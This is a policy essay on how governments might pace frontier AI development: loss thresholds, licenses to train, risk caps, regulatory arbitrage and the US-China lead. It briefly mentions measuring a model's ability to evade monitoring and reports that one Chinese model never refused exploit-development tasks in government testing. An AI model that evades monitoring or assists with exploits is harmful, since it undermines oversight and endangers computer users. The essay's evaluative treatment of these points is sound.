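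Loss has an advantage over training compute as a measure, because it falls when methods improve as well as when training runs grow. Someone at METR makes this point in a comment quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A developer that matched last year's model with a tenth of the compute would avoid a compute threshold but not a limit on loss.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as a limit. It misses everything a model learns in reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 against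 o3's 149. As 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) points out, a limit on loss would therefore have stopped the weaker model first.

Kaplan also thinks a company could easily cheat by changing its training so that the loss looks worse but the finished model is just as good. If a limit applied only to pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

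These objections are strong against using loss as the only measure, but weaker against Pachocki's proposal, which includes other measurements. Kaplan would also keep loss, and would add the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These additions are harder to measure than loss. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) reports that the abilities most useful for AI research are becoming harder to test.

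Each laboratory measures loss on its own code, so the results can't be compared. A regulator could probably solve this problem. An independent body could keep a secret test text and run every model on it, calculating the error per character because companies divide text into tokens differently. It would need access to unreleased models before reinforcement learning, which only the developers have now.

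OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, doesn't propose such a body. Published on November 30, it calls for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, with proof of adequate safeguards before anyone passes each one. According to Parekh, it gives the government no role and has no means of enforcement. Downes (2026), a researcher on education and technology, read it as "saying there are no limits". That is a little unfair, since OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models in September, at some disadvantage to itself. But a company can abandon a voluntary limit as soon as a competitor ignores it.

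Voluntary limits also create a legal problem. Antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce, and some lawyers could see a shared limit on capability as such an agreement. Leicht and Singer report the argument that the president could use antitrust law to stop the companies from coordinating. A statute would largely remove this risk, because each company would be obeying the law instead of an agreement with its rivals.

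### Power to stop a training run

Amodei wants a law requiring developers near the frontier to assess the risks whenever they start training a model or using it internally. A government agency, or private testers it licenses, would then test the model and could block its release or stop the training. Parekh calls this close to a license to train and thinks it got less attention than it deserved. Of these proposals, it is also the closest to the permission a drug company needs before a human trial.

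*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" for the plan outside Anthropic. According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was using regulation to protect itself from competition. Anthropic does stand to gain, because it already employs large safety and security teams, and a newcomer that reached the same capability would have to pay for safeguards that Anthropic has already built. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, although one morning's price is weak evidence of a benefit.

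But the plan applies only to companies at or near the frontier, so at first the costs would fall on Anthropic and its largest rivals. Amodei also opposes letting companies use compliance as a defense against lawsuits, and wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas. A company that mainly wanted protection would probably take the opposite position on both. The danger of capture seems greater later, when officials and evaluators who depend on the leading laboratories for information decide what counts as adequate safety.

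The AI Futures Project's preferred option would give officials even more discretion. Independent assessors would estimate the danger from each company, and the government would set a maximum, such as a 1% risk of an existential catastrophe per month. In principle this is the best target, because it limits the risk itself, which the other rules only approximate. A company with a safer but less efficient design could keep working, and one with a dangerous design would have to stop even if it used few chips.

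The limit of 1% a month needs more thought, however, because a company that stayed just under it for a year would expose the world to a risk of about 11%. Nobody can measure such a risk the way an engineer measures a chip's total processing performance. METR found that much of its evidence on Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, even on the easier question of how fast research was moving. Assessors would need to see nearly everything inside a laboratory, and they would still disagree about the risk.

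This makes the rule easy to misuse. Lifland and colleagues concede that a risk limit is less robust than their other options to government "malice and/or incompetence", because officials could always find an assessor who thinks a disfavored company is too dangerous. The government acted quickly in its order against Fable 5, without publishing its evidence or criteria. Amodei asks for a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions, and in his June essay he proposes limiting the power to block a model to the four dangers on his list. A court could review whether officials followed such a process much more easily than it could review an estimate of existential risk.

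## Whether strict rules move development to other countries

If California made AI developers wait before using a new model for research, a developer could try to do that research in Nevada or Singapore instead. Opponents of strict rules often assume that companies will do this, and some have, in AI and in other fields. But whether a company gains by moving depends mostly on whether the rule covers companies that work in the jurisdiction or companies that sell there.

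### What can move

A company can move some parts of AI development in a day and others only over several years.

| What moves | What it costs | What usually stays behind |
|---|---|---|
| Legal seat | Lawyers, taxes on transferred assets, a few months | Staff, chips and customers |
| Researchers | Visas, moving expenses, higher pay | Everyone who refuses to go |
| Data centers | A new site with enough power, often years of work | The old building and its power supply |
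| A training run | Copying the data, plus chips at the other end | Everything else |
| A product launch | Revenue from the country that goes without | All of the development |

A training run is easy to move if the developer already has chips in the other country. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, which is about 59 terabytes of text at roughly four bytes per token. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection can carry that in about 13 hours. A developer with large data centers in two countries can therefore start its next run in either one, while a developer without a second site has to rent or build one.

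American chip controls make some relocations harder. A developer that moved its headquarters from San Francisco to Singapore would probably lose the BIS exemption for American-headquartered companies operating there, and so lose easy access to the chips it needed.

### When moving pays

Let C be the compliance cost that a company escapes by moving, M the cost of the move, and V the profit it loses in any market it gives up, all over the same period. Moving pays only if

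C > M + V

Suppose a rule costs a developer $100 million a year, and the developer plans five years ahead. Moving its research team abroad would cost $300 million. Over the five years, it expects to earn $2 billion in the country that made the rule, before compliance costs. These numbers are invented, but they show why the design of the rule matters.

| The rule applies to | What the developer does | Cost escaped | Cost of moving | Profit lost | Net result |
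|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models built in the country | Moves and keeps selling there | $500 million | $300 million | $0 | Gains $200 million |
| Models sold in the country | Moves and keeps selling there | $0 | $300 million | $0 | Loses $300 million |
| Models sold in the country | Moves and stops selling there | $500 million | $300 million | $2 billion | Loses $1.8 billion |
| Models sold in the country | Stays and stops selling there | $500 million | $0 | $2 billion | Loses $1.5 billion |

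Under the rule on building, the developer should move. Under the rule on selling, moving saves nothing unless the developer also leaves the market, in which case it has no reason to move its laboratory. If it expected to earn only $300 million in the country, it would gain $200 million by withdrawing its product, and it could keep all its researchers where they are. A strict rule on sales can therefore keep products out of a country without driving any research abroad.

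M is the hardest number to estimate in practice because it includes the loss of nearby investors, suppliers and potential recruits, which has no market price.

### Stem cell research after 2001

In August 2001 President Bush limited federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research to cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still study new lines with private or state money. The policy made this research harder in the United States without banning it, so it is a useful test of whether strict rules move research to other countries.

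Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, used citations to measure the effect of the American policy on stem cell research. They counted how often American and foreign scientists cited 16 important early stem cell papers, and did the same for papers on RNA interference, a way of switching genes off. American scientists had pioneered both fields at about the same time, but the policy affected only stem cells. If American work fell behind foreign work only in stem cell research, the policy was the most likely cause.

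American follow-up research was about 59% below the expected level in 2002 and 2003, but only 29% below it from 2004 to 2007, and by 2007 Furman and colleagues could no longer detect a gap. Scientists at the top 25 American universities recovered almost completely. The decline was also smaller for papers with foreign co-authors than for purely American ones. Little state money had arrived when the recovery began, so the researchers think that the leading universities found other funders, while some scientists worked with partners in less restrictive countries.

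*Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) examined 1,847 papers published up to 2010 and found no significant overall effect. American scientists contributed to 34% of them, the same share as in RNA interference research. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because only 42 papers on human embryonic stem cells appeared in the five years after the first major study in 1998. The years with the largest fall therefore hardly affect a total that runs to 2010.

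Some of the research became concentrated in states such as California and Massachusetts, which began paying for it. American stem cell scientists worked with partners in permissive countries 3.9 times as often as with partners in restrictive ones, compared with 1.5 times in the other fields that Vakili and colleagues studied. The restrictive countries, including Germany and Italy, produced 11% of papers on human embryonic stem cells but 28% of other stem cell papers. This is good evidence that strict national limits reduce a country's share of a field, although the attitudes behind the limits may also have discouraged scientists.

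Neither study counted scientists who emigrated. A few scientists did emigrate, such as Roger Pedersen, who left San Francisco for Cambridge, England, in 2001. But finding a new funder or a foreign co-author was usually a much easier way around the policy than moving abroad.

### Uber's self-driving cars

Uber moved its self-driving car tests from California to Arizona to escape a permit rule. In December 2016 it began carrying passengers in self-driving cars in San Francisco without the state's testing permit, which cost $150 and required the company to report crashes and the occasions when a human had to take over. Uber argued that it didn't need a permit because an employee sat behind the wheel. California revoked the registrations of its 16 cars, and the next day Uber loaded them onto a truck for Arizona, where Governor Doug Ducey had invited the company.

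Whether the rule applied depended on where Uber tested its cars, and moving them cost little. Uber gave up no important customers, since the service was only a trial. Yet twenty other companies already had the permit and stayed, and Uber obtained one in March 2017. Uber had moved some cars but kept its headquarters in San Francisco.

In March 2018 one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Ducey suspended the tests, and Uber closed its Arizona program two months later. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the probable cause was the safety driver, who had been watching her phone. It listed Uber's poor safety procedures and Arizona's insufficient oversight as contributing factors. California's permit might not have prevented the death, because California didn't examine the software either. But Arizona had attracted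 the tests by requiring less of companies, and the tests put its residents at risk.

### European privacy law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. It applies to any company that processes the personal data of people in the EU, wherever the company is based. Under the decision rule above, it should lead companies to withdraw products but give them little reason to move.

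Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and launches of new apps fell by 47.2%. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the law and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. The number of new apps that went on to reach 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell almost as much as the total, so the missing apps weren't all failures.

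These figures are also uncertain because the law covered so many developers. Janßen and colleagues had trouble finding apps it didn't affect, so they rely heavily on comparing the store before and after the law. Other changes in the app market at the same time could explain part of the fall. Even so, the study suggests that Europe lost many new apps and that they were not developed in another country instead.

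Investors have more freedom than developers because they can put their money elsewhere. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) found that European startups made fewer and smaller deals after the law took effect, relative to startups elsewhere. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) separated the investors by location. The number of European deals that American investors led fell by about 21% relative to American deals. Deals by European investors fell by about 13%, but this change was not statistically significant.

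American investors became about 37% more likely to join a European investor in a deal, usually letting the European take the lead, rather than simply leaving. Jia and colleagues warn that promising startups may eventually follow investment out of Europe. That is plausible, but their data end in 2019 and cover investments, so they don't show how many startups moved.

Privacy rules can also bring infrastructure into a country. *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography* (Kässi and Lehdonvirta, 2026) tracked data center openings in 158 countries, 71 of which had restricted sending personal data abroad at least as strictly as Europe does. Openings did not measurably change in most countries, but they rose by about a third in economies that mainly produce goods and services for final consumers. Openings of cryptocurrency data centers, which handle little personal data,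 showed no such change, so a general push to attract data centers probably doesn't explain the result. However, the study counts buildings, and a country can gain buildings while its companies do less computing overall.

### AI companies that said they might leave

In May 2023 Sam Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the EU's planned AI Act but would "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't. Two days later he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. The company opened an office in Dublin that year and later signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models.

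Altman had threatened to leave a market, not to move a laboratory, and OpenAI's laboratory was in San Francisco anyway. He made the threat while the Act was a draft. According to documents that *Time* published the following month, OpenAI had been lobbying to keep general-purpose systems out of the Act's high-risk category. A company trying to change a bill has a reason to exaggerate how willing it is to leave.

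The warnings about California's SB 1047 concerned relocation more directly. In August 2024 OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that the bill could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Senator Scott Wiener, who introduced the bill, replied that it would cover any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based. If he was right, a company would have had to give up its Californian customers to avoid the rules. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, so the warnings were never tested.

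California's SB 53, the lighter transparency law that replaced SB 1047, took effect in January 2026. No frontier developer is known to have left the state because of SB 53. This is weak evidence about stricter laws, since moving would cost a large developer far more than the reports SB 53 requires.

Companies also leave California for reasons other than AI regulation. In July 2024, Elon Musk announced that he would move SpaceX's headquarters to Texas, citing a California law on schools and gender identity. The next month he supported SB 1047, California's AI safety bill, so it would be a mistake to attribute SpaceX's departure to AI regulation.

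### Products withheld from Europe

Europe's clearest losses so far have been product launches. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, who study how companies respond when countries' rules differ, point out that Meta and Apple, citing legal uncertainty, have delayed or avoided launching their latest AI in Europe.

Apple withheld its Apple Intelligence features from European iPhones until spring 2025, about five months after American users got them, and blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. Meta released its Llama 3.2 models in September 2024 under a license that barred people and companies based in the EU from using the versions that understand images. Europeans could still use finished products that contained those versions, but EU companies could not legally build such products.

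Neither case shows the AI Act driving research away, because its duties for general-purpose models had not yet begun and both companies already developed most of their AI in the United States. But Meta's license put European startups at a disadvantage to competitors elsewhere, which is a better reason to move than a reporting duty that would still apply after they moved. A rule on sales could therefore cause some relocation by limiting the tools that local developers can get.

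Companies may also exaggerate the role of regulation when a product is late for other reasons or when they want a law changed. A delay is better evidence than a threat because the company gives up some revenue, but it doesn't prove that the company's explanation is right.

### Manus

The AI startup Manus moved out of China in 2025, in large part because of regulation. Its Chinese founders had built an agent that carries out tasks using other companies' models. Manus raised $75 million in May in a round led by the American investor Benchmark. In July it closed its Chinese offices, laid off dozens of employees and moved to Singapore. KSL's *China orders Meta to unwind $2B purchase of AI startup Manus* explains that the move allowed its parent company to avoid both American restrictions on investing in Chinese AI and Chinese restrictions on sending technology and capital abroad. Meta bought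 Manus in December for more than $2 billion.

The move was cheap because Manus did not train its own model and so did not need a data center full of chips. It also sold mainly to customers outside China. In the decision rule, M and V were both small, and C included the chance to sell the company to an American buyer.

But the founders seem to have underestimated M. Chinese officials summoned both to Beijing in March 2026 and barred them from leaving the country. On April 27, China's state planning agency ordered the parties to undo the sale. The law firm O'Melveny noted that the order referred to the Manus "project" and named no legal entity, perhaps to show that incorporating elsewhere changed nothing. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) similarly argues that Chinese regulators look at where a company's technology, staff and data came from, and treat its legal address as a formality.

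In June, Manus's early investors were planning to buy the company back from Meta for $2 billion, and Manus was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). In August, Manus announced that it was separating from Meta and warned that some users might lose their data, according to ChinaTechNews' *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026).

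Beijing has since tightened the general rules. Regulations that took effect on July 1 extend official supervision to the whole life of an overseas investment. *China's new investment rules impact overseas expansion* (Lim and Loo, 2026) reports that advisers thought companies in sensitive fields would probably seek more approvals and move more slowly, but few expected them to stop expanding through Singapore. One entrepreneur who works with Chinese AI founders said they were largely unfazed because they already knew Chinese law would still apply to them abroad.

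Singapore has its own reasons to be careful, including its need for American chips. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said in Beijing in November that Chinese investment was welcome but that companies must not abuse Singapore's trusted position to get around American export controls (Yew, 2026, *S’pore welcomes genuine Chinese investments, but not abuse of its trusted position*). A country that wants to host companies escaping another country's rules has to consider what that other country might withhold in return.

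The Manus case shows that an AI company can relocate within months, and that a determined government can still act against it afterwards. Safety rules played no part in the case, so it is weaker evidence of whether strict ones drive companies abroad. Most democracies also couldn't undo a sale by barring founders from leaving the country, so a similar company leaving Paris or San Francisco would face less risk of having its sale reversed.

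### Money, power, people and chips

Lax regulation is only one possible reason for AI development to concentrate in one country. Europe has strict rules and few frontier developers, but it also has much less venture capital than the United States. Jia and colleagues cite figures showing that annual venture investment over the past decade averaged 0.2% of GDP in the EU and 0.7% in the United States. Since 2013, the United States has had 137 venture funds larger than $1 billion, and the EU has had 11. European regulation may have widened this gap somewhat, but a startup that moves to California for funding would have much the same reason to move without the AI Act.

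Electricity affects where companies build. Kässi and Lehdonvirta found that strict data rules brought in more data centers where power was cheap. Many of the largest American training sites are in states such as Tennessee and Texas, far from the companies' main research offices. The companies began building there before SB 53 existed, mainly because they could get land and power quickly. A researcher who saw training leave California after 2025 would need to separate this trend from any effect of the law.

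AI researchers sometimes move to countries with stricter rules. *The returnees* (Liu, 2026) describes a growing number going back to China. Since August 2023, China has required many companies to register public chatbots and submit them to a security assessment before launch. The United States has no such requirement. The returning researchers presumably care more about jobs, family and visas than about these rules. China's rules also exempt research that a company doesn't offer to the public, so they put little direct pressure on a laboratory to leave.

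Chip controls have a much clearer effect on where AI is developed. Chinese companies rented computing in Southeast Asia because they couldn't import the same chips, and operators built data centers there to serve them. The American rule of November 2026 began to drive that demand away, and the operators started looking for American customers for the same data centers, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026). In this case regulation did move AI development across borders, and it was an export control, the kind of rule that advocates of the popular argument usually consider workable.

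### Playing one country's rules against another's

Lancieri and colleagues describe AI regulation as a game with several moves. A government decides whether to regulate, and companies then comply or look for ways around the rule. If they evade it, the government either tolerates the evasion or enforces the rule more aggressively, perhaps against conduct abroad. Finally, a company can leave the market. Relocation is only one form of evasion in this account, and a company may prefer to lobby for a weaker rule.

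Governments also compete. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, 2025), the article on which this account is based, interprets President Trump's January 2025 order removing earlier AI safety requirements as a possible invitation to move operations to the United States. It argues that governments face a trade-off. If their rules differ, companies can exploit the differences. If each government closes its market to prevent this, companies have to build separate products for separate countries, which is expensive for everyone.

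A company can exploit such differences without moving any research. Under GDPR, the regulator in the country where a company has its main European office usually leads cases against it, so companies have some choice of regulator. Many American technology companies chose Ireland. Lancieri and colleagues write that these companies captured the Irish regulator and so prevented enforcement, which is too strong, since Ireland fined WhatsApp €225 million. For general-purpose models, the AI Act removes most of the choice of regulator by putting the European Commission in charge.

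Sometimes a strict rule spreads to other places instead of driving development away. If a market is too large to abandon and separate versions cost too much, a company may follow the strictest rule everywhere. People call this the Brussels Effect or the California Effect. Josephson's *A California Effect For Artificial Intelligence* estimates the chance of this for three kinds of state law: about 80% for rules on personal data used in training, 80% for rules based on a system's risk, and 20% for rules based on training compute. These are one person's judgments, but the reasoning is useful. A developer can't easily remove Californians' data from a huge collection of training text, but it can save a copy of a model just before training crosses a compute threshold, sell that copy in California, and keep training the original for other markets.

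Josephson also doubted that Californians wanted to regulate large models, but the passage of SB 53 has since shown that they did. New York then adopted text close to California's. Companies that warn of a race to the bottom tend not to mention that one legislature may copy another's stricter law.

Some writing on regulatory arbitrage offers little evidence. In United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, Tshilidzi Marwala warns that developers who find safety audits too burdensome might move to countries with fewer restrictions. The mechanism is sound, but the essay gives no example of a developer that has moved for this reason.

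### Which rules carry a real risk

Rules on how AI is used carry almost no risk of moving development abroad. For example, a bank that discriminates against borrowers in Ohio is subject to Ohio law wherever its model was developed. Rules on sale, including most of the AI Act, carry a small risk for research and a larger one for products, especially in small markets. When public funding comes with conditions, researchers mostly look for other money before they consider moving, as the stem cell scientists did.

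Strict rules are most likely to move development abroad when they apply only to research or training in a particular place. Waiting periods and limits on research compute could easily be written this way, and they would cost a leading developer far more than paperwork. If a 90-day wait cost it $1 billion a year in lost progress, moving would save it $5 billion over five years. Even if the move cost $3 billion, ten times as much as in the earlier example, the developer would still be $2 billion better off, as long as it could keep its customers.

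A state law of this type is easier to escape than a national one, because researchers can move from San Francisco to Reno without visas and take their chips without an export license. The effectiveness of SB 27, the California bill on pacing, therefore depends heavily on whom it covers. If it limited only research done in the state, developers could leave and keep all their customers. They could not avoid the law by moving if it covered every large developer that sells in California, although a court might object to one state controlling research in another.

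Drug regulators partly solve this problem by rejecting foreign trials that didn't meet their standards. A government could likewise bar a developer from selling a model unless the developer had kept to the waiting period in every country where it worked. Inspectors would need to see logs from foreign laboratories, and a developer that refused to share them would lose access to that government's market.

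The threat of losing a market deters a company from moving its research abroad only as long as the market is worth more to the company than the research. A company that expected automated AI research to give it a decisive lead might accept losing a large market for a year or two, particularly if another government offered it chips and electricity. It would still have to persuade its investors to support the move and most of its researchers to relocate.

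## What one country's rules achieve when others do not follow

The United States could lose its lead in AI even if every American developer obeyed a strict rule and none moved abroad. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.AI already build models in China and would keep doing so while their American competitors waited. The threat of losing American customers may deter developers from leaving the United States, but it does little to slow companies already in China.

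### The arithmetic of waiting alone

Suppose American companies are L months ahead and a rule delays them by D months. An independent follower makes D months of progress in that time, so the lead falls to L − D. If a share k of the follower's progress depends on the leader's new models and methods, the follower gains only (1 − k) × D, and the lead becomes

L − (1 − k) × D

The lead disappears when D reaches L ÷ (1 − k). One country acting alone cannot postpone a dangerous capability for longer than that, because the follower would then develop it first.

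| Share of the follower's progress that depends on the leader (k) | Longest delay with a lead of 1.5 months | With a lead of 6.5 months | With a lead of 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 months | 6.5 months | 9 months |
| 0.25 | 2 months | 8.7 months | 12 months |
| 0.5 | 3 months | 13 months | 18 months |
| 0.75 | 6 months | 26 months | 36 months |

The formula ignores two opposing effects. A follower that is half a year behind can still learn from the models the leader has already released, so at first it would gain nearly all of D. Once it caught up, it would have no leader to copy, and finding new methods is probably slower than copying them.

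D can also be much shorter than the waiting period a law sets. Suppose a company finishes a better model every four months and has to wait 90 days before using each one for research. If each new model makes research 20% faster than the last, the company does as much in 90 days with the old model as it would in 75 days with the new one. It loses 15 days per model, or 45 days a year. At that rate, a lead of 6.5 months would last more than four years, even if k were zero. If each new model doubled the speed of research, the lead would last about a year and a half. Both speedups are invented, but they show that a pacing rule can delay a company much less than a complete pause would.

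### How far behind Chinese models are

IFP's estimate of 6.5 months is close to the historical average. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. But Epoch AI's comparison seems to end around December 2025, before the strongest Chinese releases.

The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has measured the gap twice since. In May 2026, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier in December 2025. On cyberattack skills, it matched a model Anthropic had released in February, four months before GLM-5.2.

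Britain's AI Security Institute got similar results. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind the frontier. The best open models were six to ten months behind through most of 2025.

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead might have collapsed, partly because Kimi K3 ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in Arena's text ranking and cost 40% less. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, however, placed the model significantly below the newest frontier models at cyberattacks.

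In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 shows that the estimated gap depends heavily on the test. Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the US frontier on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, but more than half of that index consists of agent tasks and short programming problems, which developers can train for. A preliminary score on Epoch AI's index, which accounts for each test's difficulty, put Kimi K3 4.4 to 5.3 months behind.

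| Measurement | Chinese model | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026, overall | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026, cyber | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI, cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| scaling01, Epoch AI's index | Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| scaling01, Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |

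All of these figures measure how long ago American companies had a model as good as China's best one now. Someone planning a delay needs a forecast of how long China will take to match today's best American model. scaling01 extended the trends and estimated that Chinese models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview about 11 months after its release in April 2026. Moonshot's own, steeper trend gave 8.6 months. If these forecasts are right, the United States has more time for a delay than the usual figures suggest.

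Public release dates also understate the lead. Anthropic's employees had a version of Mythos Preview about six weeks before its release, and scaling01 thinks more thorough safety testing by American laboratories could hide another month of it.

The gap seems to have narrowed until the summer and may have widened since. Ahmed said in late November that it might be nine months, which would be consistent with the tighter American rules on chips and distillation.

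### How much China's progress depends on American models

Nobody has a good estimate of k. Chinese developers certainly learn from American models. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, which found increasingly sophisticated ways of training on American models' answers. The review is good evidence that the practice is widespread, but it doesn't measure how much worse the Chinese models would be without such training.

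scaling01 looked for an indirect sign. Since about August to October 2025, the leading Chinese laboratories have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index, despite having less compute. Distillation could explain this. So could the ease of following a path somebody else has found, or the choice to study the two fastest-growing Chinese laboratories. The analyst concludes only that distillation's contribution is above zero.

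The delay to Z.AI's GLM-5.5 also suggests that k is above zero, though The News International partly blames the new limits on foreign data centers. Published methods count toward k too. Barnett catalogued 17 innovations for V3, and DeepSeek could read about 12 of them in other people's papers. Not all of those papers came from American companies, and some of the methods mattered far more than others, so we can't conclude that k is 12/17.

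With a lead of 6.5 months, the delay is about nine months if k is 0.25 and more than two years if k is 0.75. Any confident prediction of how a long American pause would affect the race therefore depends on a value of k that nobody has measured.

### How the two governments reacted

Amodei called for a slowdown on September 12, 2026, and Altman and Musk publicly agreed. President Trump rejected the idea the next day. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he accepted a need for some regulation but blamed the warnings on "negative forces" he did not name. He said "whoever wins with AI wins" and thought that winning would itself help with the risks.

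Trump's worry is reasonable if the best AI will bring a decisive military or economic advantage. Even a small chance of losing the lead could then outweigh the benefits of waiting. But *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) also quotes him as saying that the United States was "leading China by a lot". If he is right about the size of the lead, one of Amodei's shorter waits would carry less risk of losing it than if Axios is right.

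The argument also depends on which danger a government fears most. One that mainly fears a more powerful China has a reason to keep every month of its lead, but one that mainly fears losing control of its own AI systems has a reason to use some of those months to make them safer, because being ahead of China would not make an accident in California any less harmful.

China's foreign ministry responded on Monday. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) quotes the spokesperson Guo Jiakun as saying that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" served nobody's interest, and reports that he called for open and inclusive development. The Chinese phrase translated as "fear-mongering" is closer to "spreading threat narratives". The Russian news agency Sputnik quotes the reporter's question, which combined the call to slow down with a claim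 that China's strength in AI could endanger American security. Guo may have been objecting mainly to the claim about security rather than dismissing the safety warnings, so his answer is weak evidence of what Beijing thinks about AI risk.

### Could American limits slow China too?

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project argue that their proposed domestic rules could also slow Chinese companies, because if American models improve more slowly, those companies will have weaker models to distill and worse algorithms and weights to steal. Their argument assumes that k in the formula is well above zero.

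I think the mechanism is real, but it overlaps with the crackdown on distillation. A Chinese company that American laboratories have already shut out gets little help from their newest models, so a pause can't deprive it of much more. A pause would matter more to someone who can steal unreleased models, because they benefit from every American advance and slower progress would leave them less to steal.

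A second group would slow American AI development only if chip controls also slowed China's. Amodei made a version of this case in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, arguing that withholding chips from autocracies gives democracies a buffer they can use to build AI more carefully.

How much time would tighter controls buy? If the largest training runs grow fourfold a year and methods improve tenfold, a follower closes a twofold gap in compute in

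12 × ln 2 ÷ ln 40 ≈ 2.3 months

At the slower rate of improvement that Epoch AI estimated in 2024, it takes about 3.4 months. Rhodium expects strict enforcement to double the American advantage in compute in 2027, so strict enforcement would make up for a delay of two or three months. That would offset between one and two years of the mild waiting rule above, which adds 45 days of delay a year, but not a long pause.

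The effect could be larger for companies that rent most of their chips. According to The Business Times, Moonshot expects that losing all its foreign compute would at least double the six months between its major releases. If its progress slowed by half, it would gain only half a month for every month that American companies waited. Its progress might slow by less than that, though, because a company that releases half as often may make bigger improvements each time.

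### What China already regulates

Graylin and Rosenwasser reject the premise that China races to develop AI while America hesitates. China has regulated recommendation algorithms since 2021, synthetic media since 2022 and generative AI since 2023. By the end of 2025, developers had filed more than 700 models with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and products must display their filing numbers. American laboratories used to say they couldn't slow down because China wouldn't, but Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that "the reciprocity had already been there" if caution depended on China reciprocating.

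China's generative AI measures of August 2023 may not slow AI development, because they apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there. Such a developer can train a model of any size, and use it to design the next one, without filing anything under these measures.

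The assessment mostly concerns content. The technical standard that providers follow requires them to prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers they sample must be acceptable. The standard lists 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination and infringement of other people's rights. A model could pass such a test and still be very good at breaking into computers.

Tests of GLM-5.2 suggest that this is a practical problem. When CAISI gave the model ten tasks that involved developing working software exploits, it never refused. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models in the test, although less often than other Chinese models. CAISI ran the published weights on its own servers. Z.AI's public service may have extra filters, but users who download the weights don't have to use any.

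China's filing system is good evidence that a country can require a check before public release and still keep up a fast pace of AI development. An American law of that kind would not be a unilateral sacrifice, because China already requires such a check. But the system is not evidence that China would match a limit on training or internal research, because it does not restrict either.

Graylin and Rosenwasser offer a better argument. Beijing discouraged its companies from buying H200s even though they were better than domestic chips. That makes more sense if the government expects a long race and wants its own chip industry before the race ends than if it wants the best model as soon as possible.

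### Making rules work across a border

A government that can't legislate for another country can still put conditions on things that foreign developers want, such as access to its market. A ban on selling models in the American market if their developers ignored American waiting periods abroad might keep an American company from moving its research.

The threat of losing American customers would be much weaker for Moonshot or Z.AI, because they have a large market at home and publish their weights, which Americans can download without buying anything. Officials could forbid American cloud companies to host such models, which would keep most businesses away from them, but research in Beijing would continue.

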